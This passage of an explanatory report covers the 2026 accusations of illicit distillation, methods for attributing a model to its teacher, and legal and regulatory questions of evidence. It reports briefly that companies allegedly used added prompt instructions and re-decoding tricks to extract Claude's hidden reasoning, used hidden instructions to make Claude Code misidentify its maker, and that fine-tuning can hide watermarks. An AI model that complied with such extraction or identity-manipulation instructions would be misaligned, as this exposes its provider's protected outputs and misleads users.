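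It is therefore unclear which DeepSeek checkpoints the agencies mean. This matters because the original R1 made DeepSeek famous, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only listed teachers that clearly predate it. The agencies may have good evidence that they did not publish, but a reader can't tell from the list what the original R1 learned or which models it learned from.

The advisory and Anthropic's report also differ on which Claude models Moonshot used. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which could help explain why an amateur analyst found the two companies' models similar in July. Anthropic says the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The only attempt to extract data from Fable that it describes in detail was Zhipu's. The two accounts may cover different periods or rely on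 different records.

### China's reply and the separate allegations

China's foreign ministry called the April memo "slander", according to a summary of an Ars Technica report on the website 4o4-ai.

The accusers object to training on a competitor's model without permission, not to distillation itself. Anthropic says that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, and the agencies call distillation legitimate and useful. In its report on the February accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins.

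"Illicit distillation" covers several allegations that require different evidence. Payment records can prove that a buyer opened accounts with stolen cards, which is wrong whatever the buyer does with the replies. Training a competing model on the replies may break the provider's terms of use, but proving it requires evidence about the student model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also allegedly sent their customers' conversations to Claude without the customers' knowledge, exposing names, email addresses and company data. This would mainly harm the customers. A company could be guilty of only one of these. For example, it could train on Claude's replies bought from a vendor without opening any fake accounts.

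ASIS International quotes a commentator named Qian, who says that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", increasingly shape how Washington sees technological competition with China.

### Why comparing weights doesn't help

Distillation adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable. How each weight changes depends on the student's architecture and current weights, so the process does not push it towards the corresponding weight in the teacher. Outsiders also cannot compare a student's weights with those of Claude or GPT-5, which are secret.

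The student acquires a tendency to assign high probability to the teacher's text and to write in a similar way. Some of the studies below measure this tendency using the student's token probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model such as Kimi or Qwen. Others need only the student's replies.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The simplest test would be to check which candidate teacher's replies a model finds most probable. This fails because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead measure how much a model has changed since an earlier checkpoint:

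score = (loss under the earlier checkpoint) − (loss under the later model)

The loss, defined in the Solar section, is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the candidate's reply. Suppose candidate A's replies have a loss of 0.90 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.60 under the later model, while candidate B's go from 0.50 to 0.45. The later model still predicts B's replies better, but the score is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so whatever happened between the two checkpoints moved the model towards A.

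Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on replies from three teachers, using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, using prompts that were not in the training data. The method was correct for all 19 students. Without the earlier checkpoint, the same calculation was wrong for every student of two of the teachers. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough to rank the right teacher first.

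They also tested seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The method picked R1 from ten candidates every time, but it was never right when they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This seriously limits its use in the 2026 accusations, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI hide or summarise their models' reasoning. The alleged distillers allegedly tried to get around this. Anthropic says that Alibaba added an instruction to each prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning. Claude also returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. Anthropic could run the test with the full reasoning, but an outside auditor usually couldn't.

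Choosing the most likely teacher from a list of candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measure the best candidate's lead over the second. They report distillation only if the lead is significantly larger than a calibrated threshold on two sets of prompts, and both sets identify the same teacher. They measured false detections by removing the true teacher from the list.

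| Students | Models used to set the threshold | Teacher detected | Wrong teacher named after removing the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 made for the study | other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| 19 made for the study | students of other teachers only | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 public students of R1 | other students of R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The second row applies to an investigator who has never seen a confirmed student of the suspected teacher. About a quarter of the tests in that row named the wrong teacher. Nineteen cases are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, even with no false positives among them. Most of the missed students had learned from Llama 3.3, which produces no separate reasoning and left a much fainter trace.

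Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. Between the two versions, the model moved most towards DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, between the two releases, which fits distillation well.

The result for R1 itself is less clear. QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1 both ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues also ran a test based on unusual characters that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use more often than other models do. They replaced those characters with plain codes and measured how much each model's loss rose. The rise was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's replies, at most 0.04 for unrelated models, and 0.94 for R1. R1's rise was more than ten times that of the known o1 students, which suggests that something else contributed, perhaps the choice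 of a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as the earlier checkpoint.

The US advisory does not list o1 among R1's teachers, and Rawat and colleagues did not include GPT-4 or GPT-4o as candidates, so their test neither confirms nor contradicts the agencies' claims. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also gave money for the research. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

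### Sentence patterns in descendants of DeepSeek-R1

An auditor may have no suitable earlier checkpoint and no access to token probabilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, which needs only the models' replies.

SCOUT replaces every word with its part of speech, so "the old model works" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. It counts every sequence of three to five labels and averages the counts over each candidate teacher's replies to build a profile. It then discards the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates and compares each of the suspect model's replies with each profile using cosine similarity.

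Raw distances can mislead because some candidates write in a way that is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore compares the suspect's distance from a candidate with the other candidates' distances from it:

Z = (suspect's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is calculated from the other candidates' distances on individual prompts. Suppose the suspect is 0.30 from candidate A, and the others average 0.32 from A with a standard deviation of 0.04, so Z for A is −0.5. The suspect is 0.40 from candidate B, but the others average 0.60 from B with a standard deviation of 0.08, so Z for B is −2.5. SCOUT chooses B because the suspect is much closer to B than the other models are. If the two best candidates have similar Z values, SCOUT can decline to choose.

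Most studies test student models straight after distillation, but Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that others had made by further training two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Ten of the twelve had received no new text from R1 during that further training. SCOUT traced all twelve models and their two distilled parents to R1, whether the prompts were mathematics problems or ordinary conversation. It did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen models DeepSeek had started from.

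Rawat and colleagues' method also traced all twelve with mathematics prompts when it used the original Qwen model as the earlier checkpoint. With conversation prompts, it traced none on one set and four on the other. If the auditor mistakenly used the distilled parent instead, the method traced only two or three on any set, because both models already carried R1's influence and it cancelled out. Someone testing a new version of Kimi or Qwen could easily make this mistake if the previous version had also learned from Claude.

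The twelve models are weaker evidence than twelve independent cases would be, since they all come from two parents and one teacher. R1's style also seems unusually easy to recognise in mathematics. When Jang and colleagues simply asked two other language models to pick the teacher from the replies, one identified it for all twelve models on both sets of mathematics problems, and the other missed only one. On conversation prompts, neither identified it for more than one. SCOUT's success on conversation prompts is therefore more impressive, but it doesn't show how well the method would recognise a student of Claude or GPT-5.

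### Training examples of guilt and innocence

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) calibrates its test by training shadow models whose history is known. Some imitate the suspect as it would be if it had learned from the teacher, and others as it would be if it had not.

The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects and shadows all started from Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and Du took 500 questions and fine-tuned 50 shadows on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher. Each learned from a random half of the questions. For every question, they measured how well each shadow predicted the teacher's reasoning, and fitted one bell curve to the distilled shadows' results and another to the independent shadows' results. The suspect's result on question i gives

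λᵢ = ln(height of the distilled curve / height of the independent curve)

which is positive if the suspect looks more like a distilled model on that question. Adding up λ over all 500 questions gives the suspect's total.

A single question is weak evidence. The AUC was 0.67, so a distilled model scored higher than an independent one only about two thirds of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations. If the questions were also independent, the gap between totals over 500 questions would be √500 times as large, or about 14 standard deviations. In the experiment, the two groups' totals did not overlap.

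The p-value comes from the suspect's rank among the independent shadows, counted as in the first section. With 50 independent shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02. Every distilled suspect reached that value, and no independent suspect did. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent shadows, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The totals fell, more so when a Mistral model wrote the paraphrases than when the teacher did, but the test still flagged all of these suspects at the 0.05 significance level.

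The paper notes that its test assumes the auditor knows some of the questions in the suspect model's training data and how the developer trained it. A provider that has identified the fraudulent accounts may meet the first condition. Anthropic's logs should contain both the prompts that Alibaba sent and Claude's replies, and anyone can compute token probabilities for a Qwen model with published weights. The second condition is much harder to meet because outsiders rarely know a rival's training procedure.

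The experiment also does not show whether the test would clear a suspect that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 rather than Claude. The independent models had learned from reference answers, never from another model's reasoning. A suspect trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning might predict Claude's reasoning better than the independent models do, simply because it had seen a lot of reasoning.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

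A watermark gives the teacher's text a feature that other text shouldn't have. With SynthID-Text, the same four tokens always bias the next word in the same way, as when "grey" fell from 70% to 49% in the earlier example. A student trained on enough of the teacher's replies learns the 49% as if it were normal usage. Researchers call such a student "radioactive" because its own replies carry a weak version of the watermark, even though its developer runs no watermarking software.

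An existing test for radioactivity looks for an excess of favoured words in the student's replies. It works only where the student happens to repeat sequences that the teacher used, and these become rarer the longer the sequence that determines the bias. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, propose a test called WM-Basin that doesn't depend on exact repetition:

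1. The auditor collects the suspect's replies to about 1,900 prompts on one subject, such as mathematics.
2. The teacher answers a different set of prompts 1,000 times over, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used.
3. For each collection of replies, the auditor calculates how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make those replies more probable. The result is a long list of numbers, called a gradient.
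4. The auditor removes the parts of the gradients that vary among ordinary models, which mostly reflect the subject and the format of the replies.
5. The auditor compares what remains of the suspect's gradient with that of each key by cosine similarity, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

If the suspect never learned from text with the real key, that key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. The p-value is therefore the real key's rank divided by 1,000, by the same reasoning as in the tests with shuffled weights and Lineup.

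Chang and colleagues distilled one watermarked teacher into 1,200 students, 50 of each of 24 kinds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of the students when the watermark's bias depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. WM-Basin mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics from the teacher. With SynthID-Text's method and three preceding tokens, it detected 78% of one kind of student. SynthID-Text normally uses four preceding tokens, which Chang and colleagues did not test and which would probably make detection harder.

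An auditor has to test the student model on the right subject. In one trial, Chang and colleagues audited the same 100 students, all distilled on mathematics, with prompts from different sources. With three preceding tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, WM-Basin detected 83% of the students with mathematics prompts from the original source, 38% and 10% with two other sets of mathematics problems, 4% with programming tasks and 1% with ordinary chat. Failing to find a watermark in a model's ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from.

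Later training on text without the watermark can hide it. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, over contexts of one to three tokens. The test in the last column requires the student's weights and the watermarked text it was trained on.

| Further training of the student | WM-Basin, replies only | Test with weights and training text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1–2% | 82–97% |
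| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 4–16% | 97–100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93–100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on clean text changed how the students wrote without erasing what they had learned. The students still preferred the watermarked words when the second test presented the original sequences. Chang and colleagues call this test idealised because an outside auditor wouldn't have the training text. But a provider that had logged a distiller's accounts might have it, and several of the accused companies publish their weights. Storing weights at 8 bits or removing 10% of them made almost no difference to WM-Basin, but rewriting the teacher's replies before training weakened it.

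These tests would probably reveal little about the campaigns in Anthropic's reports. The exchange counts Anthropic published in September end in July 2026, before it introduced Claude's text watermark in August.

### Published AI text and mixtures of teachers

A model can learn from Claude or ChatGPT without its developer sending either of them a prompt, because people post chatbot replies on websites and researchers publish large collections of them for training. Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint removes the influence of replies that both versions learned from, but not of those added to the training data in between. A shift towards Claude could therefore come from newer web pages. Watermarks could have the same problem, since a copied reply keeps its mark, but a few stray replies are unlikely to trigger detection. WM-Basin did no better than chance when at most 10% of the student's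 fine-tuning text carried the watermark.

That insensitivity becomes a weakness when a student has several teachers. If ten watermarked services supplied equal shares of its fine-tuning text, each would be at the 10% level. Rawat and colleagues also assume a single teacher at the last stage of training, whereas the US agencies list twelve teachers for DeepSeek. In addition, one model may rewrite another's replies before the student is trained on them, as Zhipu allegedly had Claude do. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the model that wrote the replies, the one that rewrote them, or neither.

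A suspected teacher may itself have learned from another model. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier checkpoint, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model. They suggest that GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ may all show the influence of OpenAI's o1. If so, the models resemble each other because they share a teacher, and reading the ranking as evidence that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model would get the direction of influence wrong.

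### When a model names the wrong maker

Models give wrong names because they have learned from another model's replies, which may have come from a public dataset (see the section on resold access). A Chinese model calling itself Claude therefore doesn't prove that its developer distilled Claude, though users often treat it as proof. The name is weaker evidence than a shift towards thousands of Claude's answers, because a handful of training examples could produce it and a system prompt can change it. The agencies report that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

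The relaying that Anthropic describes adds another possible explanation for a match, which is that Claude itself may have written the replies. DeepSeek allegedly picked out customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. A researcher who tested DeepSeek's service with one of those tools could have found a perfect match with Claude's writing habits and concluded that DeepSeek had distilled Claude, even though the replies were not evidence about DeepSeek's model. To rule this out, an auditor has to download the published weights and run the model on a separate machine.

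## Fingerprint evidence in courts and regulation

In March 2025, a Chinese court ruled that one company had copied another's AI model. The model, a camera effect that turns selfies into cartoons, is far simpler than a chatbot, but the court had to draw the same kind of inference as in the disputes over Solar Open and Pangu.

The plaintiff was the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It had trained the model on photographs and matching cartoons that artists drew by hand, and launched the effect on 15 June 2020. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a very similar effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, claiming copyright infringement and unfair competition. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided the appeal on 31 March 2025. The ruling is probably the first of its kind in China, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property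 Court*.

### What the court compared

*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Communist Party's law-based governance office in Beijing, describes four kinds of evidence:

- Output: the two effects drew cartoons with the same overall style, similar details and the same flaws.
- Models: technical experts found that the models' structure, convolutional-layer data, resolution and activation functions were highly alike. (Convolutional layers slide small grids of weights across an image, and activation functions are simple formulas applied between layers.)
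- Access: Yiruike had the opportunity to obtain Douyin's model. Camera effects like this usually run on the phone, so the model file was probably inside Douyin's own app.
- Development records: Yiruike said that an outside developer had made its effect independently. The judge explained that Yiruike had to prove this, but it never produced adequate records of the development, training or tuning.

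The court concluded from the access, the similarity and the missing records that Yiruike had very probably used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model directly.

The shared flaws are good evidence for the same reason as the misread bamboo slips in the Llama3-V case. Matching resolutions and activation functions are much weaker evidence because many image models share them. The "convolutional-layer data" could mean the trained weights, which would be close to conclusive, or only the layer sizes, which two teams could have taken from the same public design. Neither the casebook nor the Supreme People's Court's summary gives a similarity score, an error rate or a comparison with unrelated cartoon models. The missing development records were therefore very important. Upstage, by contrast, showed its training logs the day after Ko's accusation.

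The court applied Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow commercial ethics, rather than copyright law. As China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* explains, the court treated the model's structure and parameters as a competitive interest because Douyin had invested heavily in them and they attracted users. Yiruike had avoided the cost of the drawings and the training, then competed for the same users. It had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

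The court therefore had to find unfairness and harm to Douyin as well as similarity and copying. According to the Beijing casebook, judges should not apply the general clause too broadly, and similarity resulting from public research or lawful improvement should remain legal. Chinese judgments don't bind other courts as precedents do in the United States, but the Supreme People's Court put this one on its list of typical cases in September 2025 to encourage consistent rulings.

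### What different claims require

The same match between two models can be decisive in one kind of case and almost irrelevant in another. The table is simplified because the exact requirements vary by country and contract.

| Claim | What the accuser must prove | Evidence that could help | What a fingerprint can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence breach | The licence covers the model, and the accused used it in a way that broke a term | Proof of descent, the licence, the notices on the accused's product | Whether the accused had separate permission |
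| Trade-secret theft | The information was secret, valuable and protected, and the accused obtained or used it improperly | A match in the weights or an embedded fingerprint, access logs, employees' files | How the weights got out, when, and who knew |
| Unfair competition under China's Article 2 | The accused unfairly used something the accuser had invested in, and caused harm | A model comparison, shared flaws, development records, sales or user figures | Whether the use was unfair or did harm |
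| Breach of a ban on certain developers' models | The ban covers this model, and the organisation used or bought it | Documentation, lineage tests, contracts, hosting records | Who controls the service and its updates |

Descent alone doesn't establish a licence breach, because the accused may have had permission, as in the case of Composer 2.

The evidence needed to enforce a ban on particular developers depends heavily on the ban's wording. If it covers only models that DeepSeek publishes, an agency can check the label. If it also covers derivatives, the agency may need a lineage test, and under Cisco's evidence rule a similarity score alone would not be enough. For a ban on services under a foreign company's control, the agency needs contracts and hosting records instead. A chip reading is similarly limited as evidence under export rules, because it does not show who owned the chips or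 where they were. The September advisory on distillation contains accusations by government agencies, not court findings, so a buyer couldn't treat it as proof of any model's ancestry.

Trade-secret claims have become popular with AI companies. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute this partly to fierce competition for engineers and partly to the lack of other legal protection for AI technology. Under US federal law, a company must show that the accused knew, or had reason to know, that someone acquired the secret improperly. Independent development and reverse engineering are both lawful.

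In June 2026, a California federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI without permission to amend it again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI had not made a plausible case that OpenAI knew it was getting or using secrets from people who had left xAI. If copied weights were found in a company's product, it would be harder to believe that the company didn't know about the copying, but the company could still say that a contractor had supplied the model, as Yiruike did.

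In a Chinese case about industrial compressors, technical and human evidence complemented each other. China IP Law Update reports that two employees of a compressor manufacturer founded a rival company while still working there and held their shares through their spouses. The rival's product codes followed the manufacturer's naming conventions, and the manufacturer used its own secret data to reproduce the performance figures in the rival's documents. The rival had admitted to earlier misuse and promised in 2011 to stop. The Supreme People's Court ordered the defendants to pay about 166 million yuan. The matching codes and figures worked like a fingerprint, while the admission, the employment history and the documents obtained by investigators provided evidence of what the defendants knew and when events took place.

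The date a model was copied is often hard to establish. The copying must have happened after the source checkpoint was created and before the copy was released. If the original developer kept many checkpoints, finding the one closest to the copy could narrow the range.

Published weights are unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. In a case described in the Beijing casebook, the owner of a 1,505-hour collection of Mandarin speech recordings had released 200 hours under an open-source licence, and another company offered those 200 hours on its own website. The Beijing Internet Court held that the released recordings were no longer secret and that the collection wasn't original enough for copyright. However, it treated compliance with the open-source licence as an important measure of commercial ethics, found unfair competition and awarded 102,300 yuan. A developer of an open-weight model might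 bring a similar unfair competition claim in China if someone ignored its licence.

### US tests for expert evidence

In a US court, an expert would normally have to explain a fingerprint match, and the judge would first decide whether the jury may hear the testimony. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert has enough facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five considerations for judging a method's reliability, though a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them: whether it can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, peer review, standards for carrying it out, and acceptance among specialists.

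No US court appears to have ruled on a model fingerprint under these tests. Applied to the methods in earlier sections, they give roughly this picture:

| Consideration | Weight comparison | Embedded fingerprint | Behavioural signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Good: many models have a known ancestry | Good: the owner can alter marked copies and question unrelated models | Fair: services change their models and prompts |
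| Error rate | HuRef found 94.3% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate in LeaFBench | About 0.07% false positives by calculation for Chain and Hash; studies disagree about misses | LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% and missed 5% in one controlled trial |
| Peer review | Yes, for several methods | Yes, for several methods | Yes, for several methods |
| Standards | No agreed procedure | No agreed procedure | No agreed procedure |
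| Acceptance | Broad for the general idea, but not for any single score | Limited, because survival after fine-tuning is uncertain | Limited as evidence of ancestry |

The error rates are the hardest part to use properly because they apply only to cases like those in the study. LeaFBench has no mixture-of-experts models, so an expert who quoted HuRef's 1% in a case about Pangu would have a reliable method but no good evidence that it is equally reliable for mixture-of-experts models. Rule 702's third requirement is meant to catch this problem.

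Tests that match individual units, like those of Zhu and colleagues, are the best candidates for court. Their p-values depend on a few stated assumptions about how training works, and the opposing expert can check those assumptions and repeat the calculation. Ko's original comparison of Solar Open and GLM, which had no control pairs, would be among the worst candidates.

An embedded fingerprint needs a low error rate and a reliably dated digest of its question set. Without such a digest, the opposing expert could argue that the owner searched for questions that happen to match the suspect model.

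Behavioural signatures are more useful in a consumer case than in one about a model's ancestry. Lineup, for example, could help a customer prove that a relay had not supplied the Claude model it advertised, without having to prove where the substitute came from. But an expert using Lineup would have to follow its procedure closely, because reference replies from fresh conversations can make an honest relay look dishonest.

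Admissible evidence can still fail to prove a case. A US civil claim normally has to be more likely true than not, while Chinese civil courts look for a high probability. A US criminal case for stealing trade secrets requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. These standards apply to the whole claim, including access, knowledge and permission. A match from a fingerprint test with a 1% false-positive rate doesn't mean there is a 99% chance of theft, or even a 99% chance that one model descends from the other.

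### Screening 10,000 models

Suppose a company tests 10,000 models to find derivatives of its own, and 100 of them are derivatives. The test detects 96% of derivatives and has a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Derivatives | Unrelated models | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Flagged by the first test | 96 | 99 | 49% |
| Flagged by both tests, if independent | about 92 | about 1 | 99% |

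A model flagged by one test is slightly more likely to be unrelated than to be a derivative. Unrelated models outnumber derivatives 99 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. With only the flag as evidence, a US plaintiff would fall just short of showing that the model was more likely than not a derivative.

The same calculation works for a single suspect if we express it in odds:

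odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The ratio here is 0.96/0.01, or 96. In the scan, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, so a flag raises them to 96 to 99. Suppose instead that the company tests only one model, because a former employee joined the rival shortly before the model's release, and that the odds before the test are even. A flag then raises them to 96 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. It therefore matters whether an accuser started with a suspicion or found the suspect by scanning thousands of models, and an expert should disclose every model and method tried.

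A second test with the same error rates would flag about 92 of the 96 derivatives and only one of the 99 unrelated models, but the company would miss eight derivatives instead of four.

This improvement depends on the two tests making mistakes for different reasons. If the 99 wrong flags come mostly from models with the same design and training recipe, a second test that is also sensitive to the recipe may flag half of them again. That would leave about 50 wrong flags and 92 right ones, so only 65% of the flags would be correct. HonestAGI's curves and GhostSpec's singular values might fail together because both summarise the attention weights. A weight comparison and an embedded fingerprint would be a better pair, because a shared recipe may make unrelated models resemble each other but shouldn't make them give an owner's secret answers.

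When a test is run on a large number of models, a 1% false-positive rate is far too high to support accusations. Applied to the 2.75 million model repositories that Lan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face, it could produce about 27,000 wrong flags. A test with that error rate could still be good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely.

### Getting access to the weights

The best fingerprint tests need the suspect model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to hand over its weights voluntarily.

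In US civil cases, each side can ask to inspect, copy and test relevant electronic material held by the other. The court can limit requests that are out of proportion to the dispute, and can issue a protective order for trade secrets. In software disputes, these orders often restrict source code to outside experts, who read it on an isolated computer. A similar arrangement would suit model weights. The examiner could run the comparison on the accused company's premises and take away only the results.

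However, a plaintiff usually gets this access only after the judge has accepted that the complaint is plausible. xAI's case ended before that point. Someone who suspects copying may therefore be unable to get the weights without evidence that only the weights can provide. Black-box tests could help, since a complaint requires less proof than a final judgment. If a rival's chatbot gives several of the answers in a question set registered before the chatbot's release, that should be a reasonable basis for asking to see its weights.

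The examiner must also check that the company has handed over the model it sells. A hash can show that the file has not changed since the court ordered its preservation, but not that the public service runs on it. To check this, the examiner could send the same prompts to the service and the supplied model, under the same settings, and compare the replies using a method like model equality testing.

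A company may refuse to cooperate. OFweek reports that in a Chinese software case between Meishe and ByteDance, Douyin's owner, ByteDance would not submit its source code, so the court compared code recovered from the finished program and found the two programs substantially similar. Such a comparison would be harder with a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because outsiders have no finished program to take apart. A court could instead hold the refusal against the company, much as Yiruike lost partly because it produced no development records. Courts have less leverage over a foreign company with no local business or assets.

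Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, including through its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These evaluations are meant to check compliance with the Act or investigate large-scale risks, so a company couldn't simply use them to settle a private dispute about copying.

### Registered fingerprints, secret keys and independent examiners

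Before releasing a model, a developer can prepare for a dispute by giving a neutral body digests of the finished weights, several early checkpoints and the secret question set. The digests don't reveal any of this material, but they later prove that the developer hasn't changed it since the deposit. The examiner can then be sure of comparing the suspect model with the original.

Registration can't prove who made a model, because a thief could register it first. In the Mandarin speech case, the owner had an official certificate from one of China's pilot schemes for registering data. According to the Beijing casebook, the court accepted the certificate as preliminary evidence that the owner had rights in the data and had collected it lawfully, but the other side could still disprove this. It would be sensible to treat a registered model the same way. Early checkpoints would make the registration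 much more persuasive, since a thief who took only the finished weights wouldn't have them.

Secret keys create a conflict between fairness and security. The accused company needs to check the test, but anyone who learns the questions can block them, and anyone who learns a watermark key can forge the mark. A court could restrict the key to the two sides' outside experts, or give it only to an independent examiner. US federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706.

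An examiner could also measure the error rate for the case at hand. Suppose the examiner collects 199 unrelated models, with as many as possible sharing the original's design, and adds the suspect and ten known derivatives. A second person hides the names, and both sides agree on the method and threshold in advance. If the suspect scores above all 199 unrelated models, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%. If the test also recognises nine of the ten derivatives, the court knows that the test can detect derivatives of this original. If 199 suitable models can't be found, as might happen with a very large mixture-of-experts model, a method like Zhu and colleagues' shuffled copies would be more practical.

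Independent testing matters because most published results come from people with a stake in the method. Microsoft's researchers tested their own fingerprint, Chain and Hash, and Cisco sells provenance checks. This doesn't make their results wrong, but Chain and Hash did far worse when a rival team tested it.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Regulators can also require companies to create evidence before any dispute arises. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 granted the extra four months, as Ball (2026) reports in *Your AI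 Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. The duty now covers both old and new systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The code itself is voluntary. The Commission published it on 10 June, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that on 8 and 9 July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it as an adequate way to comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are good enough. The Commission's list of signatories for the marking rules includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the six Chinese companies in the US advisory.

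Most content needs two kinds of mark, such as a hidden watermark and digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content). Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the code requires one only in passages longer than 200 tokens. Even 200 tokens is short for a watermark, as the textGrain results showed.

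The marks must record whether AI generated or altered the content, but they may not tell an investigator which model was used. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists the provider's name and the model's version among the details that the code only recommends. A text watermark can still identify the provider, because only the detector with that provider's key should recognise it.

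The code uses "fingerprinting" differently from the earlier sections, to mean storing a short identifier for each piece of generated content and looking up suspect content later. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that this requires a registry database. The code makes both fingerprinting and logging output optional.

Providers must offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge, but PLMJ says they will restrict text detectors to specialists because those detectors are less reliable. Regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers are among those who get free access without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector. Investigators would then not have to ask one company after another.

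Providers must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, including other companies' content. But no common benchmark exists yet, so they can use their own tests, and they don't have to involve independent experts. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) adds that no single marking technique meets all four of the law's requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability). A court should therefore not treat compliance with the code as proof that a particular detector's result is correct.

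The Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July, exempt translations, source code and short outputs from the marking duty, Reed Smith reports. They also exempt open-source components that are not complete AI systems, which can include a model. A developer who only publishes weights may therefore have no duty to mark anything, but a company that builds a chatbot from them does.

### Labels in China

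The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require visible or audible labels identifying content as AI-generated where it might otherwise mislead people. They also require hidden labels in the file's metadata, which must include the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them.

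Online platforms must check uploaded files for these hidden labels and tell users when they find one. If a file has no label but the uploader says it was made with AI, or the platform detects other signs that it was, the platform must warn users that the content may be synthetic. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

A hidden label under the Chinese rules is more useful for attribution than the EU's minimum mark because it names a provider. But the label disappears when someone copies the text out of the file, and a forger could insert another company's name if nothing in the file is digitally signed. It also identifies the service rather than the origin of the model, so a company running a stolen model would comply by putting its own name in the label.
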